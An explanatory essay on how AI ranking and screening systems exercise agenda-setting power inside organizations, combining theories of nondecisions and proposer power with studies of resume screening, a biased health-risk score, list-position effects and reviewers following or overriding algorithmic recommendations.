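# The agenda-setting power of AI ranking, triage and routing systems inside organizations

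## What it means to control an agenda inside an organization

Large organizations receive more applications, reports, complaints and messages than their staff can read, and many now use software to score and rank them, hold some back, and send the rest to a person or a team. Whoever controls that sorting has agenda-setting power, which is the power to determine which matters reach a decision-maker, in what order and in what form. Political scientists worked out much of the theory in the 1960s and 1970s while arguing about who ran American cities. Economists added models of what a proposer can extract from someone with a veto, and of bosses too busy to check their subordinates. Nearly all of this work concerns people and committees, but it applies fairly well to software.

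A manager has five posts to fill and a thousand applications. A ranker (any system that scores cases and orders them for a person or another system) scores all thousand, and the recruiting software shows her the top fifty. She reads those, interviews about a dozen, and approves five. She signs every offer and could have refused any of the five, but she chose only from the fifty applicants the ranker scored highest.

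The software cut the field by a factor of twenty and the manager cut it by a factor of ten, but these ratios show little about how much each influenced the outcome. Suppose she had read all thousand and picked her own five favorites. If the ranker's order were unrelated to her taste, each favorite would have a one in twenty chance of making the list, and on average the list would include 0.25 of her five favorites. She would still find five people to approve, and would probably be content with them. If the ranker's order matched her taste exactly, all five would be on the list and the software would only have saved her time. She cannot tell from the fifty which case she is in.

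### Decisions, nondecisions and wants

One way to find out who has power is to see who wins disagreements. For *Who Governs?* (1961), the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl studied three areas in New Haven (urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations) and traced whose proposals succeeded and who blocked the others. Different people prevailed in different areas, and he concluded that power in the city was dispersed. Scholars who reached this sort of conclusion called themselves pluralists. By Dahl's test, the hiring manager has the power, since she wins any open argument about a candidate on her list.

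In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) objected that the pluralists saw only one face of power and missed the second, which is the power to keep matters from coming up for decision at all. In a commentary on the article, Clarence Stone (2006) read it as an attempt to describe how politics works as a whole rather than as another contribution to the dispute over which elite ran which town.

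A year later, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gave fuller definitions. It described nondecision-making as the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. It called the standing arrangement that does this the "mobilization of bias", a phrase borrowed from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. It also distinguished a nondecision from a decision not to act. A council that debates a complaint and shelves it has made a decision, whereas in a nondecision the complaint never reaches the council.

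Their example comes from Springdale, a small town that the sociologists Vidich and Bensman studied. School administrators there had real grievances. But they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts, so they kept quiet and their grievances never came to a vote.

The 950 applicants below fiftieth place are in a similar position. The manager rejected none of them because their cases never came up. The comparison is imperfect because Bachrach and Baratz used "power" in a narrow sense. In their 1963 article, A has power over B only if the two disagree and B gives way for fear of a sanction. Nobody threatens the hiring manager. Their closest category is manipulation, in which a person complies without recognizing the source or exact nature of the demand. They classed manipulation as a form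 of force because its target has no choice to make. Agenda-setting power in the ordinary sense requires neither a threat nor an intent to deceive.

Steven Lukes added a third account in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that power may work best by shaping what people want, so that no grievance forms. A manager who for years has met only graduates of the same few universities may come to think that good candidates look like them, and she would then pick the same people even if she saw all thousand applications. Whether AI adds a fourth face of power depends on who holds the power behind the ranker.

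### The dispute over evidence

The pluralists thought that nondecisions made for bad social science. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, pointed out that no scholar had done empirical research explicitly on the subject, including Bachrach and Baratz, who introduced it. He blamed the concept because the data it required were hard or impossible to get, and even the data that researchers could collect gave no basis for sensible conclusions about who had power. He also criticized the definition in their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, where a nondecision is a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger complained that, under this definition, a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision every time he wins.

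In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) argued that ordinary analysis of decisions could do everything the concept of nondecisions demanded. More usefully, he objected that the concept mixes covert control, where somebody deliberately keeps a matter off the agenda, with a general mobilization of bias, which nobody has to intend and which can also work against the people in charge. A recruiting department exercises covert control if it quietly tells its ranking software to drop anyone with a career gap. If the software drops the same people because past hires rarely had gaps, no one may have intended it, and the manager who would have liked some of them loses out too.

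Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that nondecisions are invisible. They granted in 1963 that a nondecision can't be observed directly because it is a nonevent, but argued that an observer can identify the latent issue and the values and rules that bear on it, and so can study the process even when no decision results. That reply is sound, but it leaves a great deal to the observer's judgment, as the Springdale case shows. Wolfinger reread the book on Springdale and found a Community Club that prodded the village board into action, and a board that gave way once a proposal had enough support because it wanted to avoid a rival slate of candidates.

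Comparing cases gives firmer evidence. Matthew Crenson asked why air pollution became a political issue in some American cities but hardly at all in others, and focused on explaining its near absence. Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied to Debnam in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, where they called Crenson's study first-rate and conceded that their own idea of "interest", which relied on what people themselves felt, might be too narrow for cases where nobody appears to dissent. Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but thought that his fifty-one cities had become little more than statistical artifacts.

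This argument applies differently to software, because a ranking system can leave a record of what it filtered out. An employer that keeps the log has a score for each of the 950 applicants and the rule that separated them from the fifty, and it may also have the date somebody last changed the rule. It can rerun the ranking under another setting to see who appears, or have people read some of the discarded applications, although measuring what a reviewer never saw has its own difficulties. For this part of the process, the employer may already have the data that Wolfinger called unobtainable.

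The log omits people who never applied, perhaps because they expected no hearing, and it would omit the Springdale schoolmen too. It also does not record why an unbroken career should count as a mark of quality. In their 1975 reply, Bachrach and Baratz wrote that the people who mainly exercise power in a reasonably stable polity are those who shape or reinforce the prevailing norms, precedents and procedures, and they expressly distinguished these people from the ones who decide agendas. If they are right, an employer could check every line of its ranking log and still miss the most important choices, which somebody made when writing the job description.

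### What a proposer can take from someone with a veto

Economists took up the more tractable question of how much a proposer can get from someone who can only accept or refuse the proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) provides the standard model, which is simple enough to explain with a line and some subtraction.

In a simple model, the possible outcomes lie on a line, such as the size of a budget in millions. A proposer makes one offer, and an approver accepts or rejects it without amending it. If the approver rejects it, the budget stays at the status quo, 0. The approver's ideal is 4 and the proposer's is 10, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal.

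The approver wants 4 and judges each offer by its distance from that. If she refuses, she stays at 0, which is 4 away. She accepts an offer of 6, which is only 2 away, and refuses 9, which is 5 away. An offer of 8 is exactly as bad as refusing, and by convention she accepts when she is indifferent. She therefore accepts anything from 0 to 8, and the proposer, who would like 10, offers 8. The approver has a veto, knows everything relevant and makes no mistake, yet she ends up no better off than if the meeting had never taken place. If she had written the proposal herself, the result would have been 4.

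In general, with the status quo *s* below the approver's ideal *a*, the highest offer she accepts is 2*a* − *s*. The proposer gets that or their own ideal, whichever is lower. With the ideals fixed at 4 and 10, the result depends on the fallback:

| Status quo | Range the approver accepts | What the proposer does | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −2 to 10 | offers 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | offers 8 | 8 |
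| 2 | 2 to 6 | offers 6 | 6 |
| 4 | only 4 | offers nothing | 4 |
| 6 | 2 to 6 | offers nothing | 6 |

The worse the approver's fallback, the more the proposer takes. In the bottom row, the proposer uses the same position to produce a nondecision. The approver would like to come down from 6 to 4, but the proposer would not, so the proposer never raises the matter and 6 stands.

*The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, uses Oregon school budgets to test the model's prediction about the fallback. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's operating levy, the fallback was often zero or very little spending. From 1987 through 1990, a "safety net" kept spending at no less than the previous year's nominal figure. This sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The evidence comes from one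 state and one kind of vote, but the effect is in the direction the model predicts.

In the hiring case, the fallback is five empty posts. A manager who has been short of staff since the spring will accept people she would otherwise have turned down, and this benefits a recruiting department that wants to close vacancies quickly, whether or not it plans to exploit it. A stronger fallback, such as the right to demand a fresh list, would help her. The right to search all thousand applications herself would help her more, because it works like a right to amend, and an approver who can amend gets 4.

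The model has only one dimension and one round, and it assumes that the proposer has preferences of its own and knows exactly what the approver will tolerate. A ranker has no ideal point in the ordinary sense. The 10 in the example belongs to whoever chose what the ranker should score highly, or to nobody if the target came from old data that no one examined. The model also understates the ranker's power in one respect, because its approver knows what she is giving up, while the hiring manager does not know who was in 51st place.

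### Attention and real authority

The approver in Romer and Rosenthal's model also has unlimited time. Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, thought that decision-makers lack time. In a 1971 essay on organizations in a world rich in information, he argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so abundant information makes attention scarce. At six minutes each, a thousand applications take a hundred hours to read and fifty take five. Simon's test for a new information system was whether it reduces the net demand on attention by taking in more information than it gives out. A ranker that turns a thousand files into fifty passes easily. His argument mostly supports filters, and it makes having the approver read every file a poor answer to the worries above.

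In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Simon also described uncertainty absorption, in which someone draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The people who receive it cannot easily check it, so influence concentrates at the point where the inference is drawn. A score of 83 beside a name, shown without the evidence behind it, is a clear example.

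Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this in 1997 by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into learning what the available projects are worth. If the boss learns this, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns it, the boss takes the subordinate's recommendation, as long as their interests overlap enough to make that better than doing nothing.

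Suppose the boss becomes informed in 10% of cases and the subordinate in 80%, independently of each other. The boss has formal authority in every case, but her own choice prevails in 10% of them. The subordinate's prevails in 72% (0.9 × 0.8), and in the other 18% neither knows enough and nothing happens. If the boss read enough to be informed half the time, the subordinate's share would fall to 40%. If her workload grew and she read less, it would rise toward 80%. This situation is close to what people call de facto delegation, in which a person formally decides but the system's output nearly always stands.

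A manager can reasonably approve most of what arrives if her subordinate wants roughly what she wants. Aghion and Tirole also give her a reason to check less, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled is less likely to investigate. That reason mostly disappears when the subordinate is a ranker, which scores the next batch just as thoroughly after she rejects the last one. Her rejections may still discourage the vendor or department that tunes the ranker.

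### Two gatekeepers without software

The sociologist Andrew Pettigrew watched this kind of filter at work in an English firm. In a 1972 article on the control of information as a source of power, he described a manager who stood between the board and the technical staff and computer suppliers. The board decided what to buy, but most of what it knew about the rival machines came through this manager, whose reports leaned toward a personal favorite. Pettigrew's later paper, *The Industrial Purchasing Decision as a Political Process*, covers four computer purchases by a large organization between 1957 and 1968, in a contest for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. It traces how gatekeepers inside the buying group could shape the outcome to suit their place in the firm's politics. The case shows that a board can hold every formal power over a purchase and still depend on one person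 for its picture of the options, though a single firm cannot show how common this is.

The US Supreme Court sets its agenda through a more orderly process. It receives several thousand petitions each term and hears full argument in fewer than a hundred cases. Law clerks read the petitions and write memos on them, and most of the justices share a single pool of clerks for this work. The Chief Justice then circulates a "discuss list" of petitions to consider at the justices' private conference. The Court denies every petition that is not on the list without discussion or a vote. It takes a case from the list if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear it.

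This triage is severe, and most petitioners lose without a vote. But any justice can add a petition to the list, and each has access to the full docket, so a mistake by the clerks or the Chief Justice stands only if all the other justices miss it too. The hiring manager has no colleagues who can add a candidate and cannot see the full pool of applicants.

### Why winning every vote proves little

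In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins counted how often parties in the US House of Representatives were "rolled," meaning that most of a party's members voted against a bill that passed anyway. The majority party is almost never rolled on final passage. Cox and McCubbins attribute this to its control over which bills reach the floor, rather than to persuasion or discipline.

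For example, suppose policies lie on a line, with the middle member of the whole House at 5 and the middle member of the majority party at 7. A bill that reaches the floor and is open to amendment ends up at 5, where the middle member of the House wants it. If the existing law is at 1, both members prefer moving it to 5. If the existing law is at 6, the House's middle member still prefers 5, but the move takes the law from 1 away to 2 away from the majority's middle member. The majority's leaders keep that bill off the floor, along with bills to change any other law between 5 and 9. The voting record then shows the majority winning every vote, because the bills it would have lost never came to a vote.

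Final-vote success is only a sign of agenda control, because it also fits other explanations. Members of a party may agree with one another, or the proposer may be adapting to the voters. Bachrach and Baratz took up a point of this kind from the political theorist Carl Friedrich, who called it the "rule of anticipated reactions." A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept will see them all enacted, but it would be odd to conclude from this that he has power over Congress.

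A dispute of this kind arose over New Haven. A commission of prominent citizens reviewed Mayor Richard Lee's plans for urban renewal and did not object to them. Dahl took this as one piece of evidence that business did not dominate the program. His critics wondered whether the commission, or the interests behind it, might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose. Wolfinger answered that Dahl had a great deal of other evidence, and that by the early 1960s the commission had a reputation for being under the mayor's control. He also reported that one measure for 1966, based on federal grants, put New Haven at $790.25 per resident, against a mean of $53.51 for all cities. A timid mayor would not have pursued renewal on that scale, although local businessmen may well have liked it. The commission's record of approvals fit both readings, so it took information from outside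 its meetings to advance the argument.

The hiring manager's approvals have the same defect as evidence. If she signs off on nearly everyone the system recommends, the ranker may be accurate, the recruiting department may have learned what she will sign, or the list may have left out all the people she would have argued for. The approver in the setter example also says yes every time, and would accept 4 as readily as 8. To find out which explanation is right, the employer has to look at the 950 applicants left off the list.

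## How a score and a cut-off remove cases before anyone decides

The software eliminated the 950 applicants whom the hiring manager never saw. It turned each application into data it could process, gave it a score or a grade, and set a cut-off below which no one looked at the applications. Any of these three steps can eliminate a good applicant.

### From an application to a number

Software scores a record of a person, so whatever the record omits cannot count. Older recruiting systems split a resume into fields such as degree, job titles and dates, and many score it by keywords. The usual keyword methods, which come from search engines, count the words a resume shares with the job description and give extra weight to words that are rare elsewhere. If the job calls for "financial reporting" and an applicant wrote that she closed the books each month for three subsidiaries, a keyword scorer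 gives her no credit for it. A large language model processes the whole resume together with the job description and would probably credit her with the skill.

This flexibility makes the results less stable. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measured how often a screener's decision flips when a resume's presentation changes but the qualifications stay the same. Two keyword methods had flip rates of 4.0% and 5.2%, much lower than those of the language models tested, which were small and are now dated. The paper rightly warns against counting this in favor of keywords, since a filter that rejected everyone would never flip.

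### Filters, labels and lists

A hard filter is a condition that an application must meet however strong the rest of it is, such as holding a nursing license or a college degree. Each application is checked separately, so three might pass, or six hundred. Some conditions, like the license, are requirements of the job itself. Others stand in for a quality that the employer cannot see directly, and these can exclude people who have the quality but don't meet the condition.

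*Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and Accenture, described this problem well before language models reached recruiting. It drew on a survey of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Over 90% of employers used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates at the start. For high-skills jobs, 88% agreed that the process screened out qualified candidates because they did not match the exact criteria in the job description, and for middle-skills jobs 94% agreed. The report attributed this to "negative" filters, which drop people for lacking a degree or having a gap in employment, and recommended searching for the skills a job needs instead. It also found that most companies add requirements to old job descriptions rather than writing new ones, so the filters accumulate.

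The 88% is the share of employers who think this happens, and it does not measure how many candidates they lose. Accenture also contributed free staff and expertise, and Fuller was a paid member of one of its programs. Still, the employers were describing a fault in their own hiring, which they had little reason to invent.

A graded label, such as "strong match" or "pass", can work as a cut-off even when no rule makes it one. Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two field experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform whose software interviews applicants and reports on their skills. In one of them, 25,536 applicants for a junior engineering job went to a recruiter, who could shortlist any 35. The platform had marked 287 of them as passing its thresholds. Recruiters concentrated on applicants who had completed the interview and passed.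 They could hardly have read every file, which at six minutes each would have taken about 2,550 hours, more than a working year.

A top-k list shows a fixed number of cases, k, whatever their scores, so whether an applicant appears on it depends on who else applied that week. The reviewer's capacity usually determines k. In the micro1 experiment, the 35 places matched the number of interview slots the hiring managers had. More than 35 applicants in each group had a perfect score on the platform's keyword-based resume measure, so that measure alone could not determine who got a place.

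An employer using a language model also chooses what form of answer to request, which affects who gets through. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, built 210 resumes for 14 jobs, each with a known pattern of qualifications, and had four models judge them in six formats. Numerical scores generally reflected a change in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. When a model compared resumes side by side, their order could change which one it picked. Two employers could therefore give the same model the same job description and get different shortlists because one requested a number and the other a yes or no.

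A verdict without a number also hides the cut-off. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a framework for screening resumes, has the model rate each resume from 0 to 10 on content, structure and language, then label it high or low quality without a fixed formula or threshold. An employer that uses a numerical score can lower the cut-off from 80 to 75 and see who else appears, but this framework has no fixed cut-off to lower.

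### The recall ceiling

Recall is the share of the cases people ought to see that the system shows them. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 applicants are outstanding and that the list of 50 has a recall of 0.6. The list includes 12 of the 20, so a manager with perfect judgment and unlimited time can find at most 12. Better training or a second interviewer would help her choose among the 50 but would not raise that maximum.

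The list will look good to her because about one in four people on it is outstanding, compared with one in fifty in the whole pool. The eight outstanding applicants left off the list are among 950 rejected applicants, and she would have to read about 119 of those applications on average to find one, which would take about twelve hours.

Losses also compound from stage to stage. If a degree requirement keeps 16 of the 20, and a ranker then puts 12 of those 16 in the top fifty, the stages have recalls of 0.8 and 0.75, and their combined recall is 0.6. The people responsible for each stage could report a respectable figure without ever learning the combined one.

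How much this matters depends on the task. The manager needs five people and can choose from twelve outstanding ones, so her employer may lose little, although the chance that all five of her favorites made the list is only about 5% if the ranker's misses fall at random among the 20 outstanding applicants. The eight outstanding applicants whose applications nobody read lose more. A compliance office looking for 20 serious reports among a thousand is much worse off than the manager, because it needs all 20 and its investigators will miss eight however carefully they work. It can lengthen the list, which takes more reading time, or get a better ranker.

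### What the score predicts

The people who build a ranker must choose a target, which is what its score is supposed to predict. The target must be something they have data on, which is often not quite what the organization cares about. A ranker that predicts whom past recruiters would have hired will reproduce their habits, good and bad, and its data will not show how the people they rejected would have performed. A city that ranks apartment buildings for inspection by predicted complaints will send inspectors where tenants complain, and may miss buildings where tenants stay silent because they fear eviction.

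Language-model screeners also have targets. *AutoScreen-FW* uses verdicts from several of OpenAI's GPT models as its correct answers, and treats each model's as a separate standard on the assumption that they will differ, so whether a resume counts as wrongly rejected depends on which model supplied the answers.

The best-documented case of a poorly chosen target comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied commercial software that helped a large academic hospital choose patients for a program offering extra nursing attention and appointments. The software gave every patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for enrollment. For those above the 55th, the system sent their doctors background data and a prompt to consider whether the program would help. Doctors received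 no prompt for patients with lower scores.

The score was meant to measure medical need, but it predicted the next year's medical costs. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients in the study. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. As a result, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

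The study estimates the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. That increase shows the size of the gap, but it did not come from working software. In a separate test, they trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The top group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. This comparison is the better guide to what an organization gains by choosing another target.

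Doctors' judgment did little to change the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2%. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The hospital data date from 2013 to 2015 and describe an older product, but any organization that uses a convenient record in place of what it wants to measure can make the same mistake.

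Recruiters now get some of their criteria from software as well. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiting professionals in late 2025. The recruiters generally believed they had the final say, but generative AI was helping to define job qualifications and write the rubrics for judging interviews. The sample is small, and 19 of the interviews came from 560 LinkedIn messages, so the study cannot show how common the practice is. Where it happens, a recruiter who checks the screener's results against the job description may be checking one model's output against another's.

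### How well language models screen

A common test gives a model two resumes, one clearly better qualified than the other, and counts how often it picks the better one. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, picked the better resume in 96% of pairs. Models did worse when the candidates were closely matched, and two older Llama models did poorly even when the candidates' qualifications differed more.

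A ranker that puts an outstanding applicant above an ordinary one in 96% of pairings can still leave outstanding applicants off the list when the pool is large. With 980 ordinary applicants in the pool, an average of about 39 will rank above any given outstanding one, enough to fill most of a list of fifty. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, the list includes about 15 of the 20 outstanding applicants, a recall of 0.75. The recall of 0.6 in the earlier example corresponds to a ranker that gets about 92% of pairings right.

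Real pools differ from test pairs. Many applicants for any job are plainly unsuitable, and a model should place them correctly more than 96% of the time. The ordinary applicants most likely to displace an outstanding one look almost as good on paper, and models make more mistakes on these comparisons. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide, but it shows that accuracy on pairs can be high while a quarter of the best applicants go unseen, which is why an employer should ask a vendor for recall at the cut-off it plans to use.

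### Giving the ranker better evidence

A better model cannot recover what a resume leaves out, so some developers have tried to collect more evidence before applying the cut-off. Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *Beyond the Resumé*, built a language-model interviewer that updates its estimate of an applicant's abilities during the conversation, but they tested it only on simulated applicants. The two micro1 experiments used real jobs and applicants.

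In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Aka and colleagues then randomly assigned them to recruiters who saw only resumes and resume scores, or to recruiters who also saw the interview report. A hiring manager who did not know which group each finalist came from made the final decision. Of the finalists chosen with the reports, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without them, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5). Finalists chosen with the reports had resume scores about 5.6 points lower on average, so the reports helped applicants whom a cut-off on the resume score would have put at a disadvantage.

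The second experiment tested the interview in a live hiring process with 34,493 applicants. Each group produced 35 finalists, of whom about 19 passed in the AI-interview group and 12 in the other. The gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 11.8. When the researchers reshuffled the group labels at random, about 15% of the reshuffles produced a gap at least as large. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics made the result stronger. However, the AI-interview group began with nearly three times as many applicants, which alone might explain up to 4.5 points of the gap. Two of the paper's four authors work at micro1, all the jobs were junior technical ones, and the researchers had no data on how anyone performed after being hired. Both experiments found a gain from the AI interview, and the first is reasonably convincing, but the true gain could be much smaller than 20 points.

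The platform's older records suggest why the gain might be real. Aka and colleagues used them to measure how often a statistical model ranked a candidate who passed the final interview above one who failed. For junior jobs, the model did this in 62% of pairs when it used resume scores and other conventional data, and in 79% once it also had the interview ratings. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a list of fifty would include about two of the 20 outstanding applicants at the first rate and about six at the second. Both numbers would probably be higher in a full pool, since these candidates had already passed a recruiter's screen and so were more alike than raw applicants are.

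Three-quarters of the people invited to the interview in the second experiment never finished it. They remained formally eligible, but recruiters did not consider them, even though their resume scores were only slightly lower than those of the people who finished. Aka and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Avery, Ip, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, with the largest losses among women and the most qualified. An employer that adopts such an interview may learn much more about the applicants who stay but lose some it would have wanted. The researchers estimate that the AI interview cut recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, while applicants spent about 4,170 hours being interviewed, or roughly 53 hours for each hour the firm saved.

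## How the order of a list steers the person choosing from it

The hiring manager reads all fifty applications on her list, but in a busier week she might read only the first dozen. The order of the list would then act as another cut-off, and an applicant in 40th place would be hardly better off than the one in 51st, whose application she never received.

Researchers who study web search use the examination model to describe how position affects choice. In this model, the chance that a reviewer picks an applicant is the chance that she looks at that position in the list, multiplied by the chance that she picks the applicant once she has looked. The applicant's position affects only the first probability, and the quality of the application affects only the second.

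Few organizations know how often a reviewer looks at each position, so researchers often assume a standard weight, 1/log₂(1 + rank). This weight is 1 in first place, about 0.29 in tenth and about 0.18 in fiftieth. The manager interviews about 24% of the people whose applications she reads. If her chance of reading an application followed these weights, the same application would have a 24% chance of an interview in first place, 7% in tenth and 4% in fiftieth.

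Over fifty positions the weights add up to about 13, so she would read about 13 of the fifty applications. If, as before, the list contains 12 of the 20 outstanding applicants in the pool, she reads about three of them when they are scattered at random and about five when the ranker puts them in the top twelve places. The weight also falls fastest at the top, from 1 in first place to 0.63 in second. If the top two applicants score 91.2 and 91.1, they are practically tied, but the first gets over 50% more attention than the second.

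The formula is a convention for scoring search engines and wasn't derived from observing recruiters. If a manager reads all fifty applications, the model predicts that their order makes no difference. It also assumes that her opinion of one application doesn't depend on the others she has read, which is often false.

### Measuring the effect of position

An employer can measure the position effect by shuffling the list and comparing how often managers choose from each position. Shuffling gives every position candidates of the same average quality. Counting how often managers pick the top person from an unshuffled list doesn't isolate the effect, because a good ranker puts good candidates there, and they would do well anywhere in the list.

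The National Bureau of Economic Research emails subscribers a weekly list of its new working papers. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) found that the order was effectively random and that papers listed first were about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations over the next two years. Many of the readers are professional economists choosing what to read in their own field. The last paper on the list also benefited from its position, which the standard weights don't allow for.

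*The Power of Rankings* (Raluca Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but among the hotels that people clicked on, position had no effect on whether they booked. The examination model predicts this pattern, in which position changes what people look at but not what they think of it.

Neither study involved hiring, and a recruiter with a quota of interviews to fill may read further down a list than someone booking a hotel. But both studies suggest that an employer can reduce the position effect by getting reviewers to open more applications.

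### Recommendations beside the names

A visible score or label can change a reviewer's opinion of an application that she reads in full. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants read a job description and five resumes, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates, two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men, were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuited to the job. In every round after the first, participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system.

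Since the fifth candidate was unsuitable, participants were deciding which of four similar people to leave out. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, they kept both White candidates about 49% of the time, whether they saw no recommendations or the AI recommended one candidate from each group. When the AI recommended only the two White candidates, participants kept both of them 90% of the time. When it recommended only the other two, participants kept both White candidates 9% of the time. Wilson and colleagues also tested a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked similar resumes. In that test, the AI favored White candidates for high-status jobs in about 74% of cases, and participants did so in 75%.

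Participants who said the AI's recommendations were unimportant to them were still sometimes swayed by them. Their choices barely changed when the AI followed the stereotype by favoring White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones, but shifted by about 49 percentage points when it went against the stereotype.

These effects are large, but the experiment was almost ideal for producing them. The candidates were nearly tied, so following the AI had no visible downside. Participants had no stake in the outcome, and they picked the unsuitable candidate in 15% of rounds (excluded from the analysis), which suggests they read hurriedly. The round without AI also always came first, so practice could explain some of the difference.

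People resist a label more when they have something to check it against. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), participants read eight short biographies in random order and picked the four people who belonged to a given profession, for example the four surgeons among four other physicians. Averaged over six professions, people working alone found 57.5% of the right candidates, where guessing would give 50%. With labels assigned at random they found 56.5%, so they can't have been following the labels blindly. Labels from a trained model that found 83% of the right candidates on its own raised people's results to about 72%, but labels from a model that found 85% raised them only to about 66%, although the screen looked the same with both models. An employer therefore can't tell from a model's accuracy alone how far its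 reviewers will follow it.

### The other candidates on the list

A ranker also decides whom the manager compares with whom. Suppose a hospital is hiring a nurse and values experience in clinical decision-making and patient care equally. Nurse A has three years of the first and six of the second, nurse B has six and three, and nurse C has two and five. C is worse than A on both counts, so nobody should hire C, and adding C to the list should not affect the choice between A and B. But C makes A look better, because A beats C on both skills while B beats C on only one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and C is a decoy.

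Experiments on hiring have found the decoy effect in people since the 1990s, including one in which participants judged candidates from video rather than numbers. Some attempts to reproduce it with consumer products have failed, and it depends considerably on where the decoy falls relative to the other options.

Language models are prone to the decoy effect too. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose among candidates for six jobs. In nearly every case, adding a weaker decoy candidate made the models more likely to choose the candidate it resembled, and warning them about the decoy did not remove the effect. The one exception was GPT-4 choosing a mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared only once the decoy had the same degree as the favored candidate. Both models are now old, and the candidates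 were two-line descriptions rather than resumes, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

Decoys can get onto a real list by accident. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that a database may hold a person's old resume alongside the current one. The old resume would be worse in every respect, and its presence would help the candidate. An employer looking only at the two finalists' scores could not tell that a third entry, which nobody seriously considered, had affected the choice.

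In the same experiment, the researchers ran every choice in all six possible orders and averaged the results, because language models strongly favor particular places in a list and even particular letters used to label the options. Employers that use one model to rank applicants and another to choose from the ranking may therefore get a position effect even without a tired human reader, and they can test for it by swapping candidates' places.

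### When reviewers can go beyond the list

Employers often answer worries about ranking by pointing out that a person still makes the choice, but whether this restores control depends largely on what else that person can do.

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) studies a pilot in one large American city where restaurant inspectors had plenty of freedom and used it. The details here come from an earlier draft by the same team (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022). In early 2016, the city asked each inspector to list restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. It then added the top choices of two algorithms, one that averaged each restaurant's past violations and a more elaborate one that included Yelp reviews. The city shuffled all the restaurants into a single list and asked inspectors to work down it.

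The inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on the lists. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in their top 20, compared with 27% and 29% of those that only one or the other algorithm had ranked in its top 20. Position can't explain the gap, because the lists were in random order, and working down from the top would have taken the inspectors to about the same share of each group. Dislike of algorithms probably can't explain it either, because the city said only that it had used data to add restaurants to the list.

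According to the published abstract, inspectors overrode the algorithms partly to serve other objectives, but this did not improve outcomes. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points, and those the algorithms chose averaged about five more, roughly one extra serious violation such as poor refrigeration. Inspectors said they were trying to save travel, but a restaurant chosen by an algorithm was often closer than the one they visited next. Nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were, so the algorithms' advantage might have been smaller if inspectors had followed the whole list.

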